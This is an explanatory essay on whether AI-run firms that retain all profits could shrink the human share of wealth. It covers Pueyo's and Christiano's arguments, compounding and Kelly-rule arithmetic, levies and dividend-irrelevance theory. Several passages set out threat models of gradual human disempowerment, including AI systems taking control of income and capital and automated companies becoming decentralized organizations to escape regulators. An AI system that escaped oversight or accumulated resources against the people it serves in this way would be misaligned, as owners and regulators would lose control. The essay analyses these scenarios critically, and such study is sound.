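# Could AI Firms That Reinvest Everything Outgrow Human Wealth?

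## What is the argument, and who has made it?

A company can pay its profit to its owners, or keep it and invest it. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that in a highly automated economy, companies that keep all their profit will outgrow companies that pay profit out to people, and that AI systems will come to run the faster-growing kind. On their account, compounding alone would then shrink the human share of wealth, meaning the fraction of all wealth whose final owners are people, even if nobody stole anything or broke a contract.

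Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist at the University of Barcelona, gave the fullest statement of the argument in a 2018 paper. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had published a more general model in 2014, and economists have since written their own versions. Pueyo's version starts from bookkeeping, which is easiest to follow for a single firm.

### One firm's profit

A hypothetical firm sells goods for $1,000 million in a year. It spends $300 million on materials and energy and $400 million on wages. Its machines and buildings lose $100 million in value through wear and age. This loss is called depreciation, and the firm must spend about that much on replacements to stay the same size. It also pays $20 million in interest and $30 million in tax, which leaves $150 million in profit.

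Suppose the board now sends $40 million to shareholders as dividends, a cash payment on every share, and spends $20 million on buybacks, which are purchases of the firm's own shares from shareholders who want to sell. Together these make a payout of $60 million. The payout ratio, payout divided by profit, is 40 percent. The $90 million that the firm keeps and reinvests is its retained earnings for the year. (Balance sheets use the same phrase for the running total of everything kept since the firm began, which is a different quantity.)

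If the firm's capital is worth $1,500 million, reinvesting $90 million increases it by 6 percent. If the firm paid out nothing and reinvested the other $60 million too, its capital would grow by 10 percent. The argument starts from that difference and from the assumption that the extra $60 million can be invested as profitably as the rest.

The company legally owns the $90 million, because a company is a legal person with its own assets. Its shareholders have a claim on whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. A woman with 1 percent of the shares receives $0.4 million in dividends, and her claim now covers another $0.9 million of assets. She cannot demand that $0.9 million, because the board of an ordinary company decides on dividends. But if the new assets earn what investors require, her shares should rise in value by roughly the same amount.

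So retaining profits does not by itself transfer wealth away from humans. If a firm has human shareholders and never pays a dividend, its fast-growing value is still human wealth. The argument that reinvestment shrinks the human share therefore needs a further assumption, and versions of the argument differ mostly in which one they add.

### Pueyo's thought experiment

In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) advocates degrowth, the view that societies should downsize their economies and stop treating growth as a goal. Pueyo asks what would happen if superintelligence, meaning AI better than people at pursuing virtually any goal, arrived in an economy that governments had left almost entirely to markets. Pueyo assumes that engineers can already give an AI the goals they intend, so the trouble comes from the goals that competition selects.

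Pueyo adds up the retained earnings, RE, of all firms in an economy:

RE = F_E(R, L, K) − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

F is total production, which depends on natural resources R, labor L and capital K, including intelligent machines. The subscript E marks the influence of the environment. Pueyo subtracts four things from production: wages (w for each unit of labor), returns to capital paid to households (i for each unit of capital), depreciation (δ) and net taxes (g). Most of the symbols stand for lists, since there are many kinds of labor, machine and resource.

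The term i covers both dividends and interest. Money households receive from share buybacks would belong there too, although Pueyo does not mention it. Payments between firms, including interest paid to banks, cancel out in the sum, so i counts only money that passes from firms to people. The equation has no term for rent paid to people who own land or minerals, so it understates the human claim on output.

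Pueyo then draws on economists, including John Kenneth Galbraith, who hold that firms in capitalist markets tend to maximize their growth. Ambitious managers are part of the reason, but Pueyo thinks there are others: big corporations have motives of their own as organizations, algorithms make more and more of their decisions, and firms shape what the people inside them want. Firms that grow come to make up more of the economy, much as fitter organisms do in a population. Since growth relies critically on retained earnings, economic selection should favor firms that retain more.

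Pueyo then supposes that regulation is so weak and technology so advanced that neither politics nor engineering constrains the market much. Selection then reduces every term that the equation subtracts. Taxes settle at whatever governments can negotiate in return for serving markets. Wages fall to the minimum that keeps people alive and working, or to zero if nobody needs their labor. (Pueyo does not assume that machines replace everyone, because human bodies consist of common materials that nature recycles, while machines use scarce metals.) Demand would then come almost entirely from firms buying capital goods from one another.

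Competition can also bring i, the payment to households, down to zero. Pueyo writes that firms that pay profits to people would "probably be outcompeted" by firms with "no effective ownership", which Pueyo equates with nonprofits, or by firms owned by other firms.

The equation supports selection for retained earnings, which is not yet selection against payout. A firm can retain more by paying out less, but also by producing more or wasting less. A rival of the invented firm above that earned $250 million and paid out $100 million would still have $150 million to reinvest, as much as the invented firm would have if it paid nobody. Pueyo does not spell this out, but the assumption of extreme technology helps to connect the two kinds of selection, because if every firm is already about as productive as physics allows, payout is one of the few remaining ways firms can differ. When technology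 is far from that limit, a generous firm with a better product may well win. Pueyo also concedes that it is unclear whether firms that each maximize their own growth would maximize the growth of the whole.

The assumption of weak regulation creates a problem for the argument. Pueyo describes a neoliberal government as one that exists to create and support capitalist markets, and enforcing shareholders' rights is a large part of that job. A state that does it well protects the payments to shareholders that are supposed to disappear. The argument therefore works only if managers can ignore shareholders whose rights are intact, or if the firms never had shareholders. Pueyo also cites, as a sign that human owners are becoming redundant, the fact that automated systems already determined between half and two thirds of United States share trading. That is evidence about who places the orders, because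 when a program trades for a pension fund, the fund still owns the shares and the income still supports its pensioners.

Pueyo considers whether governments could make sure that people get a share of the proceeds, and sees three obstacles. First, globalization makes it hard to take power back from markets. Second, nobody knows how to write rules for what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a "bewildering variety" of software. Third, people who take profits from the firms would be like parasites in ecology, which draw resources from organisms that surpass them in information and control. Parasites die in great numbers and persist by reproducing intensively, but people living on dividends have no equivalent strategy. Pueyo concludes that an economy in which firms keep paying people would be "an ecological anomaly", and that competition would probably end it.

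The tapeworm comparison doesn't supply a mechanism. Unlike a tapeworm, a shareholder has a legally enforceable claim, so the stability of dividends depends on whether courts keep functioning. Who counts as the parasite also depends on whom one thinks the economy is for. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has a capital accumulation equation in which the resources that AI agents extract are the predator, competing with human consumption and reinvestment for the same output.

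Few studies besides Pueyo's connect AI with economics critical of growth. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) call Pueyo's paper "an early study" and name only one other.

### Patient values

Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning firms or dividends. In its deliberately naive model, whoever controls resources in one period controls what those resources produce in the next. Christiano groups resources by the values they serve, such as a moral theory or one person's self-interest, instead of by the people who own them. Resources serving values that are mostly about the future are all invested, while those serving other values are partly spent now. The share serving these other values falls each period until the great majority of resources serve extremely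 patient values. After that the shares stop changing, and a holder with 1 percent of the world's resources keeps 1 percent for a very long time.

This is plainly false today, as Christiano says. The world's saving rate, the share of income that people save instead of consuming, is nowhere near 100 percent. Christiano's explanation is that people are the world's most important resource, and nobody can control the next generation. Parents don't reliably pass their values on to their children. An owner of 1 percent of the world's capital collects only about 0.3 percent of world output, because most output goes to wages, so the owner's influence decays. Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes. Owners die, and the managers who take over never want quite the same things.

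Machine intelligence could undo each of these. Once machines have driven wages below what a person can live on, someone who owns 1 percent of the world's resources receives about 1 percent of its income, including income from machine labor. Owners can build machines that share their values and appoint one as manager indefinitely. Even taxation might weaken if machines gained political representation and voted according to the values their makers gave them, though this step requires much stronger assumptions about the future than the others. Christiano found the whole conclusion plausible "though very far from certain".

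In the model, the most patient investors gain the most, whether they are people or machines, so a family that reinvests everything does exactly as well as a machine that does the same. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect the human winners after full automation to be those among the already wealthy who save most and invest for the long run. The model also doesn't explain how AI systems could get their first wealth. If they start with none, they have nothing to reinvest, so somebody or something has to provide a first stake. Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), suggests one source, which is value that leaks from existing owners to new entrants as an economy grows.

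*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) is the newest formal statement of the argument. It describes a "dual human-TAI economy", where TAI stands for transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people. In this economy, the AI at some point begins to administer the income from AI services, perhaps because managers under competitive pressure hand it the authority, and uses the money to buy physical capital. People also keep accumulating capital, and the AI respects their property. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka still expect the AI-owned share of capital to approach 100%.

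The conclusion does not follow from their equations alone. They deliberately leave saving behavior unspecified and support the conclusion by arguing that human cognitive work becomes negligible beside AI. But people in this economy also own machines. In the scenario on which the dual economy builds, the income share of physical capital rises towards one, while the shares of human work and AI software fall towards zero. Physical capital is then the bottleneck, so nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers and robots, and people own them at the start. To overtake people, the AI must save a larger share of its income or earn a higher return, which is Christiano's condition again.

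### A smaller share, or less to live on

Writing on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence over society step by step without any revolt by machines, distinguishes between relative and absolute losses of economic power. In a relative loss, people's share of the economy shrinks but they remain prosperous, perhaps more than ever. In an absolute loss, they can no longer buy what they used to and may eventually struggle to meet basic needs.

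Suppose people own $900 billion of a total of $1,000 billion, and some decades later they own $4,000 billion of $40,000 billion. Their share has dropped from 90 percent to 10 percent, but their wealth has more than quadrupled. Economists call the drop in share dilution. Whether it hurts people depends on what they want to buy. Their greater wealth lets them buy more of the manufactured goods that automation has made cheap, but their smaller share may matter more if they want political influence or are bidding against others for a fixed stock of land.

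Pueyo uses this last point against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that even a tiny fraction of an astronomically large output would make people rich. If food and other essentials stay scarce while everything else grows, and basic needs have to compete with other uses for the same resources, the prices of essentials rise and a tiny share of total income buys very little. Pueyo's example is recent famines, in which biofuels played a part because fuel competed with food for crops. A relative loss can become an absolute one this way, but only for goods that automation fails to make abundant.

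### Five premises and three kinds of owner

With these versions side by side, the argument comes apart into five claims:

1. Retention raises growth. A firm that keeps more of its profit expands faster than a similar firm that pays it out, and does not run short of good investments.
2. Competition rewards retention. Firms that expand faster in this way take over more of the economy (the process known as market selection), and firms that pay their owners cannot keep up by borrowing or by selling new shares.
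3. Owners cannot compel payout. Either shareholders who want cash lack the means to extract it, or the firm has no shareholders who could ask.
4. People spend a larger part of their wealth than AI-held capital does. AI-held wealth here means assets whose use an AI system decides and from which no person can draw income by right.
5. Nothing returns the difference. Taxes, wages, gifts and changes in the law do not carry enough wealth back to people to offset the growth gap, which is the growth rate of AI-held wealth minus that of human-held wealth.

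Pueyo relies mainly on the first three, Christiano relies mainly on the fourth, and everyone who makes the argument needs the fifth. How much each one matters depends on who ultimately owns the firms.

If the firm has human shareholders, retaining its profits makes them richer, even if its chief executive is an AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies that AI systems would run and people would own. It considers the objection that such companies would hasten human disempowerment, and replies in part that people would still vote and regulate. The danger in this case is that shareholders may lose control, owning a growing claim on a firm whose management no longer answers to them. That claim would be worth little if there were no way to ever turn it into cash.

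The firm's payout ratio hardly matters, however, when the shares pass to a holder that never consumes, such as a foundation that reinvests all its income. Even if the firm distributed all its profit, the human share would still fall as long as the foundation used its dividends to buy more shares and people sold theirs to pay for houses and holidays. The fall would result from this difference in spending, regardless of whether owners could compel the firm to pay out.

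The remaining possibility is a firm that never had a human owner, so no shareholder has been deprived of anything. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a mild version, in which robots become legal persons, pledge their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to the people who created them, while humans shrink to a minority of consumers. In a scenario from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), automated companies under pressure from regulators turn themselves into decentralized autonomous organizations, which run on software and have no home jurisdiction.

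Pueyo's sentence about the firms that would win groups nonprofits with firms owned by other firms, but the two are different. When one firm owns another, someone must still own the parent firm, unless it is a nonprofit or part of a loop. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 blog post about robot companies with robot investors, concluded that humans should always be "the stockholders of last resort", because people must have financed the first company in any chain of ownership. The author added a doubtful "is this right?" and allowed for exceptions. A loop of companies might form by accident, or a rich philanthropist might endow an automated charity for mathematical research and leave it to run itself. With 0.1 percent of the world's money, such a charity would have about 0.1 percent of the influence, and its share would not rise unless it grew faster than everyone else.

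## How fast could a growth gap shrink the human share of wealth?

Suppose that all wealth falls into two stocks, human-held wealth H and AI-held wealth A, and that each grows at a constant rate, g_H and g_A. With continuous compounding, after t years

H(t) = H(0)·e^(g_H·t) and A(t) = A(0)·e^(g_A·t).

The growth gap is D = g_A − g_H. Dividing one stock by the other gives

H(t)/A(t) = [H(0)/A(0)]·e^(−D·t).

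The ratio falls by the same proportion every year, and the two growth rates matter only through their difference. The human share of wealth is h = H/(H + A). If it starts at h0, then

h(t) = h0 / (h0 + (1 − h0)·e^(D·t)).

Firms with human shareholders belong in H, even if they keep all their profit. The formula also works for a foundation that never spends, with the foundation's wealth in place of A.

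If people start with 99 percent of all wealth, the ratio H/A starts at 99, and their share falls to half when the ratio reaches 1. That happens when e^(D·t) = 99, so t = ln(99)/D, or about 4.6/D.

| Growth gap | Years until the human share is 90% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 80 | 153 | 226 | 306 |
| 10 points | 24 | 46 | 68 | 92 |
| 30 points | 8 | 15 | 23 | 31 |

The decline is slow at first. With a growth gap of 10 points, the human share takes 24 years to fall by the first nine percentage points and only 22 more to fall by the next forty. Making AI's initial stake a hundred times smaller only doubles the time the human share takes to halve. If AI-held wealth began at 0.01 percent of the total instead of 1 percent, halving would take 92 years instead of 46.

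The most important assumption is that the growth gap lasts. If people started with 99 percent of wealth and a gap of 10 percentage points closed after ten years, they would still have 97 percent. For their share to fall from 99 percent to half, the yearly gaps have to add up to about 460 percentage points, whether that takes 15 years or 153.

### Where a gap could come from

A holder's wealth grows at the return it earns minus the part of it that the holder spends each year. Write r for the return and c for spending as a fraction of wealth, leaving out whatever people can pay for from wages. Then

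D = (r_A − r_H) + (c_H − c_A).

Ordinary spending can produce a gap of 3 points. This happens if both sides earn 10 percent a year, people spend 3 percent of their wealth and AI systems spend nothing. Larger gaps are harder to get from spending alone. If people spend no more than their investment income, their spending can't put them behind by more than the full return, so a gap of 30 points needs either returns of at least 30 percent or a difference in returns as well. The AI spending rate, c_A, could also be above zero, since an AI that used resources for something other than growth, such as proving theorems for their own sake, would be spending them.

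Trammell and Patel cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, because big funds can hire better managers and enter more kinds of investment. But this advantage comes from size, so in the example it would favor people, who begin with 99 times as much wealth as the AI systems. Skill at investing doesn't produce a gap either if people can buy it, and Trammell and Patel expect that everyone will eventually get the best AI advice their budget allows. Returns could still differ because of unequal access to particular companies, or because value shifts from existing owners to new entrants, which would lower r_H.

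### Risk and the Kelly rule

Two people who save equally and can buy the same investments may still see their wealth grow at different rates because they take different amounts of risk. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) gives the standard result, using the example of a gambler who receives tips over a noisy wire.

Suppose a bettor can stake any part of her money, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Staking everything on heads each time maximizes her expected wealth, which grows by 20 percent a toss. But she loses everything the first time the coin lands tails, which will happen with probability one if she keeps playing indefinitely. After many tosses, her expected wealth is high only because she has a tiny chance of an enormous fortune.

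If she stakes a fixed fraction f each time, a win multiplies her money by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Over many tosses her growth rate per toss settles at

G = 0.6·ln(1 + f) + 0.4·ln(1 − f),

which is the expected change in the logarithm of her wealth. The Kelly rule is to choose the f that makes this as large as possible. For an even-odds bet the answer is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, here 0.2. Staking 20 percent gives growth of about 2 percent a toss. At 10 percent she grows by 1.5 percent, and at 50 percent she shrinks by about 3.4 percent a toss in the long run, although every single bet is in her favor.

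Kelly showed that a gambler who follows the rule will "eventually get ahead and stay ahead" of one who stakes any other fixed fraction. Leo Breiman's 1961 paper *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* extended this to strategies that change over time. The ratio of the Kelly bettor's fortune to a rival's grows without limit unless the rival's strategy comes to resemble the Kelly strategy.

Trammell and Patel apply the result to the whole economy. If everyone has the same saving rate and the same opportunities, and at least some people invest in roughly the Kelly manner, the probability that those people own at least 99.9 percent of the world's wealth, or any other fraction short of all of it, tends to 1 over time. Both conditions matter. For example, a Kelly investor who spends 3 percent of her wealth a year can end up poorer than a timid one who spends nothing. The result also depends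 on reinvestment. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected value.

In markets, unlike in bets on a coin, prices respond to the bettors. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys models that include this response. In one of Blume and Easley's own models, a trader who saves at the highest rate and spreads her savings according to the true probabilities ends up with all the wealth. In their later work, traders choose their own saving rates, and attitudes to risk then have no effect on who survives if markets are complete, meaning that traders can insure against every possible event, and total output stays within fixed bounds. Survival depends instead on patience and accurate beliefs. In incomplete markets, even accurate beliefs may not help, because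 over-optimistic traders can push asset prices so high that sensible traders reasonably decide to save less and, as a result, do not survive.

If compounding machines took over the economy, output would not be bounded, so the model in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) may be closer. In that model, investors disagree about how fast the economy grows, and risk aversion does affect who survives, along with patience and accurate beliefs. With realistic numbers, however, selection among investors is "excessively slow", and slight differences in preferences can let an investor with badly wrong beliefs win.

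AI firms could outgrow human investors by taking more risk. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* (2011), report the economist Paul Samuelson's view that real investors behave roughly as if they staked half the Kelly amount. Half the stake gives about three quarters of the extra growth, as in the coin example. If full Kelly investing beat safe assets by 8 points a year, people staking half the Kelly amount would beat them by 6, leaving a gap of 2 points. The human share would then take some 230 years to fall from 99 percent to 50 percent. Taking more risk doesn't widen the gap indefinitely, because an investor who stakes twice the Kelly amount grows no faster than safe assets.

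People could follow the Kelly rule too. But Trammell and Patel note that AI agents may be easier to commit to a policy than people are, and the Kelly rule takes some commitment, since it can require staking 98 percent of one's wealth on a near-certain bet. Christiano observed that today's investors don't seem to choose their risks to maximize their share of the world economy.

### Does spending keep pace with wealth?

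The constant gap in the table assumes that people spend a constant fraction of their wealth. Someone with a hundred times as much money would have to spend a hundred times as much on herself, and keep raising her spending in proportion as her wealth grew. If her spending grows more slowly than her wealth, the result changes completely.

Suppose that people start with wealth W, earn a return r and spend a fixed amount C every year, with no wages. Their wealth after t years is

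(W − C/r)·e^(r·t) + C/r.

If people start with wealth W, earn a return r and spend a fixed amount C each year, it is as if they had set aside C/r to fund their spending forever and left the rest to compound. Had they reinvested everything, they would have W·e^(r·t) after t years. The fraction of this that they lose by spending approaches C/(r·W) over time.

If people spend a fixed amount each year equal to 3 percent of their starting wealth, and earn a 10 percent return, they eventually have 30 percent less than if they had spent nothing. With a 30 percent return, they have 10 percent less. If AI-held wealth earns the same return and none of it is spent, a human share that starts at 99 percent settles at 98.6 percent with the 10 percent return and 98.9 percent with the 30 percent return. A human share that starts at 50 percent settles at 41 or 47 percent. If people instead spend 3 percent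 of their current wealth each year, their share falls from 99 percent to 50 percent in 153 years and keeps falling towards zero, whatever the return.

Fixed spending is almost harmless when returns are very high and does more damage when they are low. At a 2 percent return, people who spend 3 percent of their starting wealth each year draw down their capital and run out after 55 years.

Assuming fixed spending is too favorable for any society that gets richer, but spending can grow considerably without driving the human share to zero. If spending grows at a rate m, the lost fraction becomes C/((r − m)·W). With a return of 10 percent and initial spending of 3 percent of wealth, people lose 60 percent of the wealth they could have had if spending grows 5 percent a year, and 75 percent if it grows 6 percent. Their share still settles at about 97.5 and 96 percent, respectively. At 7 percent,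 the lost fraction reaches 100 percent because spending grows exactly as fast as wealth, which is the proportional case again. The human share goes to zero only if people forever keep raising their spending at least as fast as their wealth grows.

Trammell and Patel cite evidence that the rich save a larger share of their income than the poor, and that saving rates keep rising with income even among the richest. In a 2026 interview, Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could turn his stake in Meta into dividends and spend them but leaves most of it to compound. The economist Alex Imas replied that most people who build fortunes do so for comfort and status, and eventually buy things. He added that if capital became so plentiful that its returns fell, the rich would have less reason to invest and would consume more.

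Philip Trammell answered in the same conversation that some people do seem to want wealth without limit, but that they have not taken over the economy so far because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Such losses scale with wealth, even when daily spending doesn't. If each generation lost half its fortune every thirty years, the effect would equal spending about 2.3 percent of wealth a year, and a human share of 99 percent would halve in two centuries. The case for proportional spending therefore depends more on heirs and bequests than on luxury spending, and longer lives or tighter trusts could change how much wealth is lost that way.

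Over time, total human wealth also depends mainly on the people who save the most. Suppose the owners of a tenth of human wealth reinvest everything and ensure that their heirs do the same, while everyone else spends 3 percent of their wealth a year. If everyone, including the AI firms, earns the same return, the human share settles near 91 percent. Wealth would be very unequal, because the savers would hold nearly all of that share. This calculation leaves out effects on wages and returns, which models of classes with different saving rates include.

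### A yearly levy

A government that could tax AI-held wealth could stop the decline without closing the gap. Let it take a fraction τ of A every year and add the money to human wealth. AI-held wealth then grows at g_A − τ, while people gain τ·A on top of their own growth. Writing R for the ratio H/A, these two changes give

dR/dt = −(D − τ)·R + τ.

If τ is smaller than D, the ratio stops moving when R = τ/(D − τ). The human share is R/(1 + R), so in the long run

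h = τ/D.

If τ equals or exceeds D, the human share rises towards 100 percent.

If AI-held wealth would otherwise grow 10 percentage points a year faster than human wealth, an annual levy of 2 percent on AI-held wealth, paid to people, holds the human share at 20 percent in the long run. A 5 percent levy holds it at half. Suppose that without a levy, AI-held wealth would grow at 15 percent a year and human wealth at 5 percent. The 2 percent levy lowers the growth of AI-held wealth to 13 percent. When AI-held wealth is four times human wealth, the levy adds 8 percent a year to human wealth, which then also grows at 13 percent, so the shares stay constant.

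The levy works only if people save the proceeds. If they spend them, the levy narrows the growth gap only from 10 percentage points to 8, and the human share still goes to zero. The two cases look similar for decades, with the human share falling to half after 61 years if people save the money and after 57 if they spend it. After a hundred years, the share is 22 percent if they save and 3 percent if they spend.

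*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) used a computer model to study how taxes affect wealth inequality among households. Taxes on wealth cut the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and 1 when one holder has it all, from about 0.63 to about 0.15. An income tax that paid for a basic income barely changed it. The result depended mainly on how widely returns differed between holders.

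A levy distributed as capital would come closer to the formula than one distributed as cash. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to make large firms transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. They argue that people must not be able to sell or accumulate such holdings, or the effect on inequality would collapse.

The levy rate needed to protect a given share rises in proportion to the gap. To keep half of all wealth against a gap of 30 points, people would need a levy of 15 percent a year. A gap that large would probably occur in an economy with very high returns, where capital is hardest to keep in one country. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal capital in two countries who puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital as the other after around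 a decade at a 5 percent return, or after a year at a 100 percent return.

American law generally requires foundations to spend 5 percent of their assets a year. Trammell and Patel think this minimum would mean little if interest rates were many times higher. A foundation would still grow in that case, but by the formula, spending 5 percent a year takes 5 points off its growth rate at any interest rate. If people spent only 3 percent of their own wealth a year, their wealth would grow faster than the foundation's.

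### When the share falls and people get richer

A 10-point gap in growth rates halves the human share of wealth in 46 years, whether human wealth is growing, flat or shrinking. If AI-held wealth grows at 10 percent and people spend all their investment income, human wealth stays the same over that period. If AI-held wealth grows at 20 percent and human wealth at 10 percent, human wealth multiplies by 99. If the rates are 8 and −2 percent, people lose three fifths of their wealth because they spend more than they earn.

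*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) builds the same distinction into a model of stock prices, in which a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption but lowers households' share of it, while owners of private AI capital gain. Households still consume more if the total grows by a larger factor than their share shrinks. If total consumption tripled, they would consume more as long as they lost less than two thirds of their share. Trammell said in the interview with Patel that when machines rapidly make goods cheaper to produce, a small amount saved today buys a great deal of them next year.

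Greater wealth may not buy people more land. Growiec and colleagues warn that a human economy and an AI economy on one planet could come into conflict over land, energy and minerals, even if AI systems had respected human property until then. Without a conflict, people's share of land would still fall along with their share of wealth if both sides kept the same proportion of their wealth in land. In the prosperous case above, people would be 99 times richer but own about half as much land as when they began. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at about 5 percent of world income today and think that share may stay low for a long time, so the loss could be minor for generations. They also presume that the share would climb towards 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories filled the world.

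## Do dividends matter if owners can sell shares instead?

The growth formulas count a firm with human shareholders as human wealth even if it never pays a dividend, because the profit it keeps should raise its share price. A shareholder who wants cash can sell a few shares, which economists call a homemade dividend. If a homemade dividend is as good as a real one, shareholders lose nothing when a firm pays no dividends, however fast it outgrows firms that pay them.

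### Miller and Modigliani's proof

The economists Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani gave the formal version in *Dividend Policy, Growth, and the Valuation of Shares* (1961). They held fixed what a firm earns and what it invests, and let the dividend vary. Suppose that in the coming year a firm earns profit X, makes new investments I and pays dividends D, and that all its shares together are worth V at the end of the year. If the profit doesn't cover both the investment and the dividend, the firm sells new shares to raise the difference, N:

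N = I + D − X.

Those who owned the firm at the start of the year finish it with the dividend, plus all the shares except the new ones:

D + V − N = D + V − (I + D − X) = X − I + V.

The dividend cancels out. A bigger dividend gives the old shareholders more cash but lowers the value of their shares by the same amount, because the firm has to sell more shares to outsiders. A smaller dividend can make N negative, which means the firm buys back its own shares. The same reasoning applies to every later year, so V doesn't depend on later dividends either.

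In *The dividend puzzle* (1976), the economist Fischer Black illustrated the result with a choice between two gambles. One pays $2 today and either $54 or $50 tomorrow, with equal chances. The other pays nothing today and either $56 or $52 tomorrow, also with equal chances. Apart from a day's interest on $2, there is no reason to prefer one to the other.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The firm's investment plan is fixed, so paying a dividend never means building less.
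- There are no taxes, and issuing or trading shares costs nothing.
- Shares sell at a fair price, and no buyer or seller is big enough to move it.
- Managers don't waste money. NYU Stern's *When Are Dividends Irrelevant?* states this as a condition on leftover cash, which must go into investments that are at least worth what they cost.

### One owner, two sources of cash

Suppose a woman owns all of a firm whose capital is worth $100 million. The firm earns 10 percent a year, the same return investors could earn elsewhere, and she spends 3 percent of her stake at the end of each year.

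Suppose an investor owns all of a firm worth $100 million. After one year the firm is worth $110 million, and she wants to take out $3.3 million. If the firm pays her that as a dividend, she still owns all of it, and it is worth $106.7 million. If the firm pays no dividend, she can sell 3 percent of her shares for $3.3 million and keep 97 percent of a firm worth $110 million, which is also $106.7 million. Either way, her wealth grows by 6.7 percent over the year.

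Strictly speaking, the version with a dividend breaks the assumption of a fixed investment plan, since the firm invests $3.3 million less. That makes no difference to her here, because the investments the firm skips would have earned only what she could get elsewhere. A firm that stuck to its plan would pay the dividend and sell $3.3 million of new shares.

| After 50 years | Value of the firm | Her fraction | Her wealth |
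|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend, slower growth | $2,560 million | 100% | $2,560 million |
| Dividend, replaced by new shares | $11,739 million | 22% | $2,560 million |
| No dividend, she sells shares | $11,739 million | 22% | $2,560 million |

The firm that retains everything ends up 4.6 times as large as the firm that pays dividends and grows slowly, much as Pueyo's argument predicts, but the woman is equally rich in both cases. After selling 3 percent of her remaining shares fifty times, she owns about 22 percent of the larger firm. The other 78 percent, worth $9,179 million, belongs to whoever bought her shares.

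If the buyers were other people saving for retirement, people still own the whole firm. If the buyer was a foundation that reinvests all its income, the foundation now owns most of it. But paying dividends would not have made the foundation any less wealthy. It would have kept the money it spent on her shares and invested it in other assets at 10 percent, and after fifty years it would have owned $9,179 million of those instead. The woman and the foundation each end up with the same wealth whatever the firm's payout policy.

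Under the proof's assumptions, a law that made every AI firm pay out its profit would change the human share of wealth only if it also changed how much people spend. The economist Nicholas Kaldor built a model of shareholders who spend part of their capital gains, as the woman does.

Such a law might even lower the human share. DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner (2008), in *Corporate Payout Policy*, mention that some investors live on dividends and never sell their shares, as a rule of thumb. People who follow this rule save more when firms retain more of their earnings. If the woman followed it and her firm paid no dividend, she would spend nothing from the firm and still own all of it after fifty years.

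### Taxes, fees and unfair prices

In practice, people pay taxes and fees, and Black argued that these mostly favor retention. Most American investors at the time paid more tax on dividends than on capital gains, and paid the tax on gains only when they sold. Selling small numbers of shares can be expensive, but Black suggested that a firm could automatically buy back a few shares from each investor at regular intervals, for about the cost of paying dividends. Meanwhile, a firm that pays a dividend and then raises the money again typically loses several percent of it in underwriting costs. So taxes and fees should, if anything, leave the owners of a firm that retains its earnings slightly better off than the owners of one that pays dividends.

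Fair prices matter more to a shareholder who sells shares for income than to one who lives on dividends. DeAngelo and Karpoff (2026), in *MM, Coase, and Corporate Finance*, point out that owners can't always trade at fair prices when some investors know more than others. Suppose AI systems know the firm better than the woman does, and she always sells to them at 10 percent below what the shares are worth. To raise cash equal to 3 percent of her stake each year, she has to sell 3.3 percent of her shares. After fifty years she owns 18 percent of the firm instead of the 22 percent she would have kept by selling at fair prices, a loss she would have avoided if the firm had paid her the cash as dividends.

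### The share that never pays

Owners who sell shares to create a "homemade dividend" take no cash out of the firm. The money comes from the buyers, who expect the shares to pay out eventually or expect to resell them. So the reply to Pueyo depends on what happens if the firm never pays its shareholders.

DeAngelo and DeAngelo (2006), in *The irrelevance of the MM dividend irrelevance theorem*, argue that Miller and Modigliani excluded by assumption the case in which a firm keeps its free cash flow. Free cash flow is the cash left after a firm has funded every project that earns at least its cost of capital. Miller and Modigliani's proof holds investment fixed, so all of this cash has to go to shareholders every year. The firm can pay a larger dividend and sell shares, or pay a smaller one and buy shares back, but it can't keep the money. The proof therefore compares different ways of paying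 out the same cash and doesn't show that paying out less is harmless. DeAngelo and DeAngelo conclude that once firms may keep free cash flow, payout policy matters in the same sense as investment policy.

Miller's defenders regard this as a restatement. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood* (2015), the economist Douglas Diamond replies that hoarding cash is itself an investment decision, and that Miller and Modigliani would have agreed that a bad investment lowers the firm's value. The finance scholar Carlo Alberto Magni, in *Relevance or irrelevance of retention for dividend policy irrelevance*, also holds that dividends can remain irrelevant when a firm retains cash, as long as it invests that cash at a fair return. Handley (2008), in *Dividend policy*, reconciles the two camps by accounting for buybacks and the cost of self-serving managers.

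Much of this dispute is about what to call an investment. For AI firms the important distinction is between paying late and never paying. Suppose the $100 million firm retains everything for T years and then hands all its capital to its shareholders. They receive 100·1.1^T million dollars. Discounted at 10 percent a year, that is worth

100·1.1^T / 1.1^T = $100 million today.

In this arithmetic, a firm that pays out after five hundred years is worth as much today as one that pays tomorrow. But if the firm never pays, its shares have no fundamental value, because that value is the present value of all the cash their holders will ever receive. The shares might still trade at a high price for as long as each buyer expected to find another, as in any bubble. Suresh Sethi, who later worked on completing Miller and Modigliani's proof, notes that they set aside this exception, the "legendary company"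 that never pays, in a footnote.

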